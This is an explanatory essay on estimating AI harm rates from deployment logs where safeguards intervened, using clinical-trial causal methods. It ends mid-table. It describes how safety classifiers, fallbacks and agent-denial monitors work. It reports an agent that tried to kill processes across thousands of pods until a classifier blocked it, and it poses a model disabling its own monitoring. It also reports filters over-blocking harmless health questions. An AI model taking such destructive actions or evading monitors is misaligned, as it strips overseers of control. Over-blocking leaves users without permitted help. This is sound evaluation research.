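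The bias probably comes from how patients started the second medicine. The chance of starting at any given visit was 50% for a patient with a score of 29 and 95% for one with a score of 32. At baseline the average score was 27 with a standard deviation of about 7, so nearly four in ten patients were already above 29. Deleting every score after the start removes most of the information about patients with severe disease, so the mixed model has to extrapolate their decline from that of milder cases. Leaving out later data is safe only if the model for the remaining patients extends correctly to the missing ones, as it did by construction in Bartlett and Daniel's simulations.

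The assumption behind G-estimation was also true by construction. The second medicine improved a patient's score by 2.6 points on average, regardless of their existing treatment, the severity of their disease or when they started the medicine. The benefit varied between patients only at random. Lasch and colleagues took the size of the effect from large meta-analyses and argue that the same evidence justifies applying it across the range of severity in their trial.

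That is a better defence than most analysts could offer. The second medicine belongs to an approved class with trials of its own, so analysts don't have to learn its effect from the Alzheimer's trial. Lasch and colleagues also suggest building this outside evidence into the estimate, perhaps with Bayesian methods. They accept that the assumption could fail in a disease that progresses quickly, because patients may reach a stage during the trial at which the medicine works less well.

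In a stress test, every patient with a score above 40.5 started the medicine, so no untreated patients remained above that score. The bias grew only slightly, and not in the drug's favour. This is encouraging for a medicine with a constant effect. However, the test didn't vary the effect with severity, and an effect that varies this way would be the most serious problem when there are no untreated patients to compare with.

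The same group had already reported advantages for G-estimation in a 2022 study of trials disrupted by COVID-19 and in another of Alzheimer's trials in which patients could start the second medicine at only one visit. Lasch and colleagues say these studies show that G-estimation sometimes outperforms methods that treat later values as missing. Bartlett and Daniel believe that both studies assumed an event whose effect does not vary with the treatment or with the covariates recorded before it. If so, the two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often such events occur. The second Alzheimer's medicine could plausibly have an effect like this, but insulin probably does not.

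### Diabetes trials, real and simulated

Olarte Parra and colleagues found that the methods broadly agreed in the real diabetes trial, but this is only weak evidence for the assumption of shared effects. About 9% of the patients took insulin. At that rate, later outcomes could reduce the standard error by at most 5%, and even a sizeable interaction would bias the estimate only a little.

Simulating such a trial is more informative, because the right answer is known and the event can be made more common. *Simulation study report* (Ristl, Jespersen and colleagues, 2026), produced for the European Medicines Agency, compares methods on simulated trials with monthly HbA1c measurements over a year. Most scenarios had 98 patients and a true difference without rescue medication of −0.49 percentage points. The researchers ran each scenario 10,000 times.

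The table gives the bias, with the root mean squared error in brackets. A positive bias means the method understated the drug's benefit.

| Method | Uses outcomes after rescue | Rescue replaces the drug, 10% of patients | Rescue replaces the drug, 34% of patients | Rescue added to the drug, 10% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed model | No | −0.003 (0.196) | −0.008 (0.230) | −0.003 (0.195) |
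| Weighting | No | 0.005 (0.199) | 0.015 (0.239) | 0.005 (0.198) |
| Imputation | No | 0.012 (0.201) | 0.038 (0.247) | 0.012 (0.199) |
| G-formula | Yes | 0.011 (0.201) | 0.028 (0.235) | 0.018 (0.191) |
| G-estimation | Yes | 0.017 (0.201) | 0.125 (0.241) | 0.001 (0.198) |

When 10% of patients needed rescue, the methods were about equally accurate. When 34% did, G-estimation underestimated the drug's benefit by a quarter, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 87% of trials.

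Ristl and colleagues attribute this failure to their simulation of rescue, in which patients stopped taking the study drug when they started rescue medication. G-estimation subtracts the effect of the rescue medication, but this leaves the outcome of a patient who took the study drug for only part of the year. The G-formula used the same later outcomes with much less bias, probably because the researchers had recoded patients as untreated from the start of rescue. Later data carry much less risk of bias if the analyst knows what the event changed and includes that change in the model.

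In the same scenario with a drug that does nothing, stopping the drug has no effect on the outcome. About 39% of patients needed rescue, and G-estimation had the smallest root mean squared error of the five methods, 0.202 compared with 0.236 for the mixed model and 0.245 for weighting. This substantial gain from later data disappeared when the drug worked. An analyst can't use this result to choose a method, because the purpose of the trial is to find out whether the drug works.

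When patients took rescue medication on top of the study drug, as in the Alzheimer's trials, G-estimation had almost no bias and the highest power, 72.2% against 71.3% for the mixed model. But its false positive rate was 3.4%, compared with 2.7% for the mixed model and a target of 2.5%, so its advantage of less than one point in power could easily come from rejecting the null hypothesis too often in general. The G-formula's lower root mean squared error, 0.191 against 0.195, is a small but more convincing gain, although its confidence intervals were also somewhat too narrow.

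Ristl and colleagues favour the mixed model for its low bias and high power in many scenarios, and weighting where rescue is common and false positives are the main concern. Earlier results favoured G-estimation, a conflict they attribute to differences in estimands, simulated data and models. Their data suited the mixed model because HbA1c was almost the only time-varying factor that influenced who received rescue. In a trial where doctors also responded to glucose and side effects, the other methods would have more variables to adjust for.

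### When nobody recorded the reason for the event

Later data can also help with a problem that precision doesn't solve. Ristl and colleagues simulated cancer trials in which patients in the control group could switch to the experimental drug once their disease progressed. They wanted to compare survival as if nobody had switched. Both weighting and a standard survival model that stops following patients when they switch discard the data from after the switch.

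A *rank preserving structural failure time model* keeps the data from after patients switch treatment. It assumes that the drug stretches survival by the same factor whenever a patient takes it. The analyst tries different factors, uses each one to calculate how long every patient would have lived without the drug, and looks for the factor that makes these survival times match between the two groups. They should match because the trial assigned patients at random. This is another form of G-estimation, and it doesn't require the analyst to know why patients switched.

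In scenarios where an unrecorded patient characteristic influenced both switching and death, weighting and the standard survival model were biased, while this model had little or no bias. However, it had low power, and it was strongly biased when the drug's effect varied between patients. Ristl and colleagues conclude that it may not be the first choice for a randomised trial. But its errors arise from different sources than those of weighting, so if the two estimates differ greatly, at least one set of assumptions is wrong.

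The approach is strong because treatment is randomised and the event is receiving the trial's own treatment. An ordinary deployment log has neither feature. If a company ran only one model, with no random assignment, it doesn't have two groups to make equal.

### Samples the size of a deployment log

Deployment logs are much larger than trials, which further weakens the case for pooling. If the top row of the interaction table described 500,000 cases instead of 500, the standard error without later data would fall from 0.168 to about 0.005, but the pooled estimate would still be off by 0.246. The pooled estimate's mean squared error would be roughly 2,000 times that of the estimate without later data.

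The invented log of 20,000 conversations is already large enough for the bias from including the refusals to outweigh the gain in precision. Without the refusals, the estimated harm rate with the filter off has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points. Including them lowers the estimate by 1.4 points, so even if pooling removed all sampling error, the bias would add far more error than pooling removed.

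Very rare behaviours are the exception, because precision depends on how many times the behaviour appears, not on the number of conversations. Suppose an AI model tries to disable its own monitoring in one unflagged run out of 100,000. A million unflagged runs then contain about ten attempts, and the standard error is about a third of the rate. Suppose also that pooling would cut the variance by 36%, as it did at the highest event rate when the statistical model was correct, and would introduce a bias of 10% of the true rate. Pooling would then lower the mean squared error, as a fraction of the squared rate, from 1/10 = 0.100 to 0.064 + 0.010 = 0.074.

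With 100 attempts on record, the mean squared error is 0.010 without pooling and 0.0164 with it (0.0064 from variance plus 0.010 from squared bias), so pooling makes the estimate worse. The two methods have equal error at about 36 attempts. If the bias were only 3% of the rate, pooling would give the lower error up to about 400 attempts.

These numbers are for a bias of known size, but an evaluator with ten recorded attempts can't estimate that size well from the log. Ten attempts are too few to show whether the type of task or the tools available affect the behaviour equally in flagged and unflagged runs. A company can often wait for more traffic or run more tests, unlike researchers whose trial has a fixed number of patients. An evaluator who can't get more data needs another reason to believe the effects are the same in both kinds of run, such as knowledge of how the safeguard works.

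## Do flagged and unflagged interactions follow the same pattern?

The requirement of shared covariate effects comes from clinical trials. Applying it to AI logs is an extrapolation that neither Bartlett and Daniel nor the companies running the safeguards make. The algebra is the same for conversations as for patients, and the main difference is where the later data come from. After a safeguard fires, the log may continue with a stock refusal, a second model's answer, the same agent's reaction to a denial, or the user's next attempt. Sometimes it continues as it would have if the safeguard had not fired.

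### A stock refusal

Developers on Amazon's cloud platform can apply a ready-made filter to a model. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "Block" setting that replaces flagged content with a standard message. The message is the same whether the model would have written something harmful or harmless.

In the log of 20,000 conversations, pooling such messages with the unflagged answers lowered the estimate from 10.5% to 9.1%. The drop comes from averaging a slope of 0.19 among the unflagged conversations with a slope of zero among the flagged ones. With two risk groups, the sum of squared deviations that weights each slope is the number of low-risk conversations times the number of high-risk ones, divided by their total:

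$$S_0 = \frac{9{,}500\times 2{,}000}{11{,}500}\approx 1{,}652, \qquad S_1=\frac{500\times 8{,}000}{8{,}500}\approx 471.$$

The pooled slope is therefore

$$b=\frac{1{,}652\times 0.19+471\times 0}{1{,}652+471}\approx 0.148.$$

The estimate starts from the 4.3% harm rate among unflagged conversations and adjusts it upward because high-risk conversations make up only 17.4% of unflagged traffic but 50% of all traffic. With the filter off, the model predicts a harm rate of 4.3% + 0.148 × 32.6% = 9.1%.

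The refusals could have affected the slope more than they did. Least squares gives more weight to groups in which the covariate varies more, a property that *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026), an econometrics paper, credits to work by Angrist in 1998. Because 94% of the flagged conversations are high-risk, the risk group hardly varies among them, and each one counts for only about 40% as much as an unflagged one. If the filter had flagged no low-risk conversations, $S_1$ would be zero and the refusals would have no influence on the slope.

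The 9.1% also depends on using least squares. A logistic regression with a term for the flag can fit the 8,500 harmless refusals by pushing that term's coefficient towards minus infinity. The refusals then have no effect on the slope, and the estimate returns to 10.5%. Software may warn that the model has not converged, and if the analyst responds by penalizing large coefficients, the refusals will again affect the estimate somewhat. Leaving the refusals out avoids this problem without losing anything.

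### Another model takes over

Claude's fallback is the best-documented case of a second model answering in place of the first. When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, the service reruns the request on another model in the same conversation, shows a notice, and labels the answer with that model's name. The replacement model depends on the topic and the user's chosen model. The rules in force in December 2026 come from Anthropic's support page for the Fable models and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

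| Model the user chose | Flagged for biology | Flagged for cybersecurity | Flagged for developing frontier language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | No switch | Opus 4.8 | No switch |

Requests that try to extract a model's internal reasoning get no replacement answer. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide Anthropic published on launch day, describes Opus 4.8 as the only replacement, but the rules have since changed. A log from June to December can therefore contain answers to flagged biology questions from two different Opus models, and an analyst who treats "the fallback" as a single event combines them.

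The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so an attachment can trigger one even when the user's message looks harmless. An analyst whose covariates describe only what the user typed will have trouble explaining why some cases were flagged.

The switch also affects later turns. In the apps, the Opus model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, and changing back may set off the safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation. For developers who have configured fallbacks, Anthropic's documentation describes "sticky routing", in which later requests in that conversation usually go straight to the replacement model for about an hour after a switch. Those answers carry no fallback marker because no classifier blocked anything on that turn.

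An analyst who looks only for the marker will attribute answers that Opus wrote to Fable 5. Suppose there are 3,000 unmarked answers on a risky topic. Fable 5 wrote 1,000 of them, with a harm rate of 20%, and Opus wrote the other 2,000 after a switch, with a harm rate of 5%. The apparent rate for Fable 5 is (200 + 100)/3,000 = 10%, half the true rate. Analysts can avoid this mistake because the response includes the name of the model that answered and the usage record lists every attempt. Bricken and colleagues warn that statistics recorded against the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs.

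### How like a change of drug is it?

A patient who switches from one diabetes drug to another still has the same body and disease. A high HbA1c on the new drug suggests that the diabetes is hard to control, and probably would have been on the old drug too. Olarte Parra and colleagues note that trials increasingly keep measuring patients after such changes.

The request and the user also stay the same when Opus replaces Fable 5, so if Opus gives a harmful answer, the request could probably have drawn one from Fable 5 too. Fable 5 can also affect Opus's answer. Opus reads Fable 5's earlier answers in the conversation, though the service removes Fable 5's private reasoning. When a classifier stops a streamed answer partway, Opus continues from the text Fable 5 had already written, so each model writes part of the final answer. If the request isn't streamed, Opus starts the answer from the beginning.

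But the evaluation is meant to assess Fable 5, which produces no further output after the switch. In the trial simulations, too, later data distorted G-estimation most when rescue medication replaced the study drug. A patient who adds insulin to glimepiride more closely resembles a system whose safeguard modifies its behaviour without taking over.

Conversations with several turns raise a further problem. When Olarte Parra and colleagues applied the G-formula to the diabetes trial, their software fitted one model for each changing covariate to pooled data from all visits. The equivalent for a chat log would be one model of the user's next topic, fitted to turns before and after the switch. Unless it includes a term for the switch, that model assumes that people ask Opus the same follow-up questions they would have asked Fable 5.

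### When a second model does no damage

How much the replacement's answers distort the estimate depends on how its harm rate varies with risk. Writing $b_0$ for the slope among unflagged conversations and $b_1$ for the slope among flagged ones, the error from pooling in the log of 20,000 conversations is

$$(\bar L-\bar L_0)\,\frac{S_1}{S_0+S_1}\,(b_1-b_0) \approx 0.326\times 0.222\times (b_1-b_0)\approx 0.072\,(b_1-b_0).$$

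Only the difference between the slopes matters. The harm rates below are invented, and in every row the true rate of harmful answers with the filter off is 10.5% of conversations.

| What answers the flagged conversations | Harm rate, low-risk | Harm rate, high-risk | Slope among the flagged | Pooled estimate with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 0% | 0% | 0 | 9.1% |
| A model half as harmful | 0.5% | 10% | 0.095 | 9.8% |
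| A more harmful model | 2% | 35% | 0.33 | 11.5% |
| A model with a constant shift of 3 points | 4% | 23% | 0.19 | 10.5% |

In the last row the replacement is more harmful than the original, but pooling causes no problem, because the harm rate is three points higher in both risk groups and the term for the flag absorbs the difference. A much safer replacement can't fit this pattern. The original model's harm rate on low-risk requests is only 1%, so a constant shift could lower the rates by at most one point, to 0% and 19%. For rare behaviours, shared covariate effects on this scale therefore nearly rule out a much safer replacement.

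They are more plausible on a multiplicative scale. The model that is half as harmful has rates of 0.5% and 10%, so high-risk requests are 20 times as likely as low-risk ones to draw a harmful answer, as with the original model. A regression for the logarithm of the harm rate would fit these data exactly and give an estimate of 10.5%. It would give a wrong estimate for the last row of the table, where the ratio is under 6. An analyst therefore has to choose the scale on which to assume the pattern is the same, and nothing in Anthropic's documentation would determine that choice.

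Even if the shift were constant, pooling would reduce the standard error of the 10.5% estimate only slightly, from about 0.45 to 0.39 percentage points, and graders would have to read 8,500 more answers.

### The same agent after a denial

When a safeguard denies an agent's action, the model under study keeps controlling the agent. This seems more promising than a fallback, but the model now has new information and, in Claude Code, new instructions.

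Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as "deny-and-continue". When the classifier denies a command, the agent receives the denial in place of the command's result, along with an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer path. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks a person. Because the agent acts after a denial having just been corrected, it will tend to look careful in the log of the remaining session.

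In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors during training jobs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. In this incident and two others, Claude then either found a safer path or checked with the user. The blocked commands are much better evidence of what Claude would have done without the flag than what it did afterwards.

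Most of the actions the classifier blocks may be harmless. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. On a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. If one action in a thousand were dangerous (an invented figure), the classifier would block about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions in every 10,000, along with about 40 harmless ones.

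According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds another route after a mistaken block, so the final result is probably close to what it would have been without the block. After a correct block, the result is different because the block prevents the harm. The denial therefore has almost no effect in about 40 of the 48 cases and a large effect in the other 8. An analyst who compares the average results of runs with and without a denial could find little difference and so misjudge the effect in all 8 cases where it was large. Subtracting one common effect from every case, as simple G-estimation does, would overcorrect the harmless cases and undercorrect the dangerous ones.

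### What agents do when a tool says no

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran an experiment that allows a direct look at shared covariate effects. They studied failed searches rather than safety denials, so the evidence is by analogy. They took 557 questions, removed the articles containing the answers from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, and gave the questions to agents that could search the index. In one condition, the search tool returned irrelevant passages as usual. In another, it returned a message that it had found no reliable results. Every agent faced every question in both conditions, so the data include its behaviour without the message, which an ordinary log lacks.

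The questions came from two sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require linking two articles. The table shows how often three of the agents declined to answer, which was the right response, and how much that rate differed between the two sets.

| Agent | Usual tool: Natural Questions | Usual tool: HotpotQA | Gap | Tool announces failure: Natural Questions | Tool announces failure: HotpotQA | Gap |
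|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 41.3% | 19.9 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 40.7% | 25.1 | 34.2% | 80.3% | 46.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.6 | 2.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |

If covariates had the same effects in both conditions, each agent's gap would also be the same in both. For Qwen3-32B the gap disappears, much as the link between risk and harm disappears when a system gives stock refusals. For Haiku 4.5 it nearly doubles. It stays about the same only for Opus 5.5, which mostly ignored the announcement and answered from memory. The assumption held best for the agent that reacted least to the event, so the later data were most usable for the agent that needed the least correction.

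The wording of the announcement also affected how often Haiku 4.5 declined to answer. It declined 57% of the time on average with a plain explanation, and 81% of the time when Chandradevan and colleagues added a sentence suggesting another query or the answer "unknown". Another agent, Search-R1, almost never declined. It searched more often before answering, and in 72% of its wrong answers after an announced failure, its reasoning included a finding it had never seen.

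If safety denials work similarly, logs from different versions of the same product may not be comparable. *Choose a permission mode*, in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, states that since version 2.1.208 the agent in most sessions receives only the fixed words "Blocked by classifier" as the reason, where earlier versions gave a written explanation. Unattended runs also originally ended when they reached the limit on repeated denials. According to the current documentation, the denied action doesn't run and Claude keeps working. Runs with many denials therefore produce longer logs than before, although the agent itself may not have changed.

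### The user tries again

With automatic switching off, a flagged request on Fable 5 pauses the conversation. The user can edit the message and try again on the same model, or send it to a less capable one. If the edited message passes, Fable 5 itself answers, but it is answering a different question from the one that was flagged.

An analyst who substitutes the model's answer to a reworded request for the missing answer to the original can underestimate harm. Suppose users in the invented log respond to a block by asking for something milder, and the model's answers to the milder high-risk requests are harmful 8% of the time. Applying that rate to the 8,000 blocked high-risk conversations adds 640 harmful answers instead of 1,600. The estimated rate of harmful answers with the filter off drops from 10.5% to 5.7%, which is further off than it was with the stock refusals. If the user only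 corrected a typing error, the second answer is a fair substitute for the first, but the analyst should find out why one version passed and the other didn't before relying on it.

Some users don't try again after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals change what users do next, using public chat logs from 15 models. Because models choose their words with some randomness, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, so comparing these cases is close to running a randomized experiment. Kireyev divided the logs by model and source, which gave 13 combinations with enough data for a precise estimate.

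In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to write again, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. In one of those six, GPT-3.5-turbo on a pool of risky conversations, the estimate was that a refusal made users 8 points more likely to write again, with a confidence interval from −6 to +22. Kireyev attributes that estimate to persistent users who kept retrying the refused request.

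These were mostly refusals by the models themselves, and a filter's notice might affect people differently. Still, the result is a reason for caution about anything logged after the first block, because the people who remain are a selected group and the selection differs between services. Kireyev's analysis stops at the user's next message because the conversations diverge too much after that to compare.

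*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes two students who reacted differently when ChatGPT declined a request. One rephrased the question as a request for advice, got an outline, and then asked for and received a sample response. The other had asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a colouring book, which it declined because it couldn't see the images. The student replied "dumbass" and left. An analyst who models only the conversations that continue learns about people like the first student but not about those who leave.

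### Events that change nothing

Some safeguards, such as AWS's "Detect" setting, record what the filter found but take no action. A flagged conversation then continues with the model's own answer, so the analyst observes the outcome without the intervention and should code the conversation as R = 0, because nobody intervened.

Coding it as an intervention would introduce an error. Suppose the invented filter had run in this mode, and graders found harmful answers in 4% of the flagged low-risk conversations and 23% of the flagged high-risk ones. Adding those to the 495 harmful answers in unflagged conversations gives 2,355 out of 20,000, or 11.8%, without any model. An analyst who instead fits the pooled regression and sets the flag to zero gets 10.5%, because the regression treats the greater danger of the flagged requests as an effect of the flag and removes it.

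When Claude Code asks before running a command and the user approves, the command runs as the agent proposed, so the run still shows nearly what the agent would have done without the prompt. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these prompts, and many seem to do so by reflex. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. This is poor oversight, but it makes the analyst's estimate easier because the human check rarely changed what the agent did. Plan approval differs because users reject 39% of plans, and a rejected plan changes the rest of the run.

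Earlier denials can also cause a prompt. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and an approval lets automatic mode resume. The agent chose the approved action itself, but it did so after several corrections, so the whole run still counts as one with an intervention.

Some flags that leave the answer in place are not harmless in this sense. Claude Code has a separate check that scans files, web pages and other tool results for attempts to hijack the agent. When it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to what the agent reads. The log shows the agent continuing to work, as it would after a flag that is only recorded, but the agent's input has changed. Fable 5's original hidden limits were a more extreme case of an intervention that left the answer looking ordinary. AWS also offers a "Mask" setting that replaces personal details with tags such as {NAME}. An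 evaluator can still use the rest of a masked answer, unless they are counting leaks of personal details.

### Testing before pooling

Outcomes from flagged interactions can safely help estimate what happens without the intervention only if four conditions hold. The log must correctly record which model answered and whether anything intervened. The covariates must date from before the intervention, so the topic of a reworded request doesn't qualify. At least one covariate must have the same effect in flagged and unflagged interactions, on the scale the statistical model uses, and that model may share only the effects that are the same in both. Flagged and unflagged cases with the same covariates must have been alike to begin with, as every method that relies on earlier data alone requires.

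The equal-effects condition is the only one that an analyst can test with the outcomes themselves. The simplest test is to fit the two groups separately and compare the slopes, or equivalently to add an interaction between the flag and the covariate. In the invented log, the slopes are 0.19 and 0, and the difference is about 21 times its standard error, which is strong evidence against pooling the refusals. Econometricians have more general tests. *Two-Way Mean Group Estimators for Heterogeneous Panel Models with Fixed T* (2025) proposes one for whether data from units with different slopes can be pooled, given repeated measurements on the same units. Its methods don't yet cover covariates that respond to earlier outcomes, such as a user's next question, which usually responds to the last answer.

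These tests are weak when few answers are graded. If graders could read only 400 randomly chosen conversations, about 10 would be flagged and low-risk. About three times in four, a comparison of slopes would then miss the replacement that is half as harmful.

Even with unlimited data, equal slopes can't show why the two groups differ in level. Suppose that in a fallback log, the harm rates in the two risk groups are 4% and 23% for flagged conversations, and 1% and 20% for unflagged ones. The gap is three points in both risk groups, so the interaction test passes. Opus may have caused the extra three points, in which case the original model's rate with the filter off is 10.5%. Or Opus may behave just like the original model, and the classifier may have picked out the more dangerous requests within each risk group. Then the rate is 11.8%, the same as when the filter only recorded its flags.

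An evaluator can separate these explanations by sending the unflagged requests to Opus as well. If Opus also gives harmful answers to 4% and 23% of these requests, the extra harm comes from Opus. If it gives harmful answers to 1% and 20%, the flagged requests were more dangerous than their risk group suggests. In a clinical trial, this would mean giving insulin to patients who don't need it.

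## What if the safeguard always fires on some requests, or knows more than the analyst?

Ignoring everything recorded after a flag avoids the distortion from stock refusals and replacement answers. But the 10.5% estimate for the log of 20,000 conversations is still valid only if some requests of every kind get through the filter (positivity) and those requests are as dangerous, on average, as similar ones it stopped (exchangeability). A good filter tends to break both conditions, because its purpose is to find the most dangerous requests and stop all of them.

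### Nobody left to compare with

Suppose the filter had flagged all 10,000 high-risk conversations and none of the low-risk ones. The log would show 100 harmful answers to low-risk requests and nothing about the high-risk ones. Weighting would not reveal the problem. Every low-risk conversation was certain to go unflagged, so each gets a weight of 1. The estimated harm rate would be 1%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, even though the true rate could be 10.5%.

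Olarte Parra and colleagues describe the same failure in diabetes trials whose protocol gives rescue medication to all patients above a glucose threshold and no others. Weighting then returns the plain average of the patients who never needed rescue. Such a rule is ideal in one respect, because rescue depends only on recorded measurements and there is no hidden reason for it. Other statisticians have advocated missing-data methods for this situation. Olarte Parra and colleagues agree that imputation and the G-formula can give the right answer, but only by extrapolating, and the trial provides no information about whether the extrapolation is reliable.

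Extrapolation can be very inaccurate even when a model fits the recorded data almost perfectly. Suppose a filter gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 50. The analyst fits two curves to the harm rates below the threshold, a quadratic and an exponential that doubles every ten points.

| Risk score | Recorded harm rate | Doubling curve | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
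| 10 | 0.20% | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 20 | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.37% |
| 30 | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| 40 | 1.60% | 1.60% | 1.59% |
| 80 | None, always blocked | 25.6% | 7.6% |

These two curves differ by more than a factor of three at a score of 80, yet graders would have to read hundreds of thousands of unflagged answers to tell them apart. Choosing between them requires evidence from outside the log, such as tests of the same model without its filter. The analyst can also narrow the estimand to the kinds of request that sometimes get through, which gives a sound estimate but leaves out the requests the filter was built to stop.

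### Five hundred health questions

The launch version of Fable 5's filter came close to always firing on some medical topics. Adiniaev and colleagues found that 243 of their 500 consumer health questions (48.6%) went to the fallback model before Fable 5 had written anything. Another 21 answers broke off partway, so Fable 5 completed fewer than half. They sorted the questions by medical field and, separately, by what each question asked for.

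| Kind of question | Questions | Sent to the fallback model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 36 | 32 | 88.9% |
| Reproductive and obstetric | 29 | 23 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 34 | 68.0% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 5 | 26.3% |
| Prognosis or severity | 160 | 101 | 63.1% |
| Definition | 276 | 137 | 49.6% |
| Diagnosis | 34 | 1 | 2.9% |
| Treatment | 21 | 0 | 0% |

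The sample was the first 500 questions in alphabetical order from a set of 3,173. It over-represents questions about prognosis because a question's opening words often reveal its type. When the researchers standardised their results to the mix of the full set, the overall rate hardly changed. It was 48.8% when adjusted for question type and 47.5% when adjusted for medical field.

The filter left all the treatment questions with Fable 5, so they cause no problem for estimating its unfiltered behaviour. Oncology is harder because only four questions are left to represent 36. The words in a question seem to have mattered at least as much as the field. The filter caught 21 of the 22 questions containing "survive" and all ten containing "spread". Catching all ten doesn't prove that such questions never get through, because a filter that let one in ten pass would still catch ten in a row about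 a third of the time. The researchers entered each question only once, so they can't tell whether the filter always catches a particular question or just usually does.

The few questions that got through also differed from the rest. Fable 5 answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" but the service sent "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" to Opus 4.8. An analyst who knows only that both are about cancer would use Fable 5's answer to the first question to estimate its answer to the second, although one concerns a symptom and the other a prognosis. Adiniaev and colleagues warn that wording and medical content vary together in their data, so they can't say which set off the filter.

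These rates apply only to June 9 to 12, 2026. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on June 12 after the US government imposed export controls, and brought it back on July 1. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the returning version had a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged more harmless coding requests than before. For the August update that made biology fallbacks much rarer, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to allow and block. The new rules described exemptions for harmless uses in detail. Anthropic also consulted experts inside and outside the company and retrained the classifier on new data. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could also expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

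After the August update, everyday questions about symptoms and lab results should mostly reach Fable 5, so positivity probably holds for them now. It probably still fails for requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic continues to send to another model. If Fable 5 itself stayed the same, its August answers about ovarian cancer are good evidence of what it would have written in June. To use them, the analyst has to assume that the date doesn't matter. Adding the date as a covariate would bring back the positivity problem, because so few of these questions reached Fable 5 in June.

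### A classifier that sees more than the log

Even if the safeguard lets through some requests of every kind, those requests may not be typical of their kind. In the log of 20,000 conversations, the analyst sees only a two-way risk label, while the classifier uses the full text. Suppose that 35% of the 8,000 high-risk conversations it flagged would have ended in a harmful answer, instead of 20%. There would then be 95 + 5 + 400 + 2,800 = 3,300 harmful answers, and the true rate with the filter off would be 16.5%, not 10.5%.

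Giving the analyst the full text may not be enough. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that starts with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. These are the numbers the model computes while it processes a conversation, and transcripts don't contain them. When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier checks it. Anthropic found that the two detect partly different things, so an analyst who ran a copy of the second classifier on the transcripts still couldn't reproduce all of the system's decisions.

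The system also checks the answer as the model writes it, so the filter can act on the outcome that the analyst wants to estimate. Suppose 100 users send the same request and, because the model chooses its words with some randomness, 20 of them would get a harmful answer. The filter stops 18 of those and none of the harmless ones. The log then has 82 completed answers, two of them harmful, for a rate of 2.4%. Without the filter, the rate would have been 20%. Adjusting for data from before the answer began cannot close this gap, because all 100 conversations had identical covariates at that point.

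A company could log the classifier's score and adjust for it. If the filter fires whenever the score passes a fixed threshold, the score determines every flag, so exchangeability holds. But then no unflagged conversation has the same score as a flagged one, so positivity fails completely. Adjusting only for the risk label leaves the analyst with unflagged conversations to compare against, but the comparison may be misleading.

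There is some reason to think 10.5% is too low. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are likely harmless, and according to its account of the redeployment, a request must look very clearly safe to avoid triggering them. The requests that get through should therefore be the safest of their kind. This "safety margin" also means that many flagged requests are harmless, so the harm rate among them should be far below 100%.

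The health questions show why an analyst shouldn't assume even the direction. Adiniaev and colleagues also sent all 500 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 10.3% of the questions that Fable 5's filter had rerouted and 27.2% of the others. Judged by Gemini's refusals, the rerouted questions were more innocuous than the rest. Those refusals are a poor measure of danger, and the two companies' systems screen for different things, but the result doesn't fit the idea that a flag is a general sign of risk.

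### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without any assumption about the flagged conversations, an analyst can still work out the lowest and highest possible answers. At one extreme, all 8,500 would have been harmless, and the rate is 495/20,000, or 2.5%. At the other, all would have been harmful, and the rate is 8,995/20,000, or 45%. In general,

$$P(Y=1,R=0)\;\le\;E(Y^{r=0})\;\le\;P(Y=1,R=0)+P(R=1).$$

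The gap between these *bounds* is the share of conversations flagged, here 42.5 percentage points. Unlike a confidence interval, it doesn't narrow as the log grows, because some outcomes are never observed. For a filter that flags one conversation in 2,000, the gap is only 0.05 points, which may be narrow enough for estimating the overall rate of a common fault but not the rate of rare catastrophes.

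A *sensitivity analysis* shows how the estimate changes between the extremes. Writing $h_{\text{low}}$ and $h_{\text{high}}$ for the harm rates that the flagged conversations in each risk group would have had without the filter,

$$E(Y^{r=0}) = \frac{495 + 500\,h_{\text{low}} + 8{,}000\,h_{\text{high}}}{20{,}000}.$$

The low-risk rate hardly matters, since only 500 conversations depend on it. With that rate kept at 1%, the results are as follows.

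| Harm rate assumed for flagged high-risk conversations | Estimated rate with the filter off |
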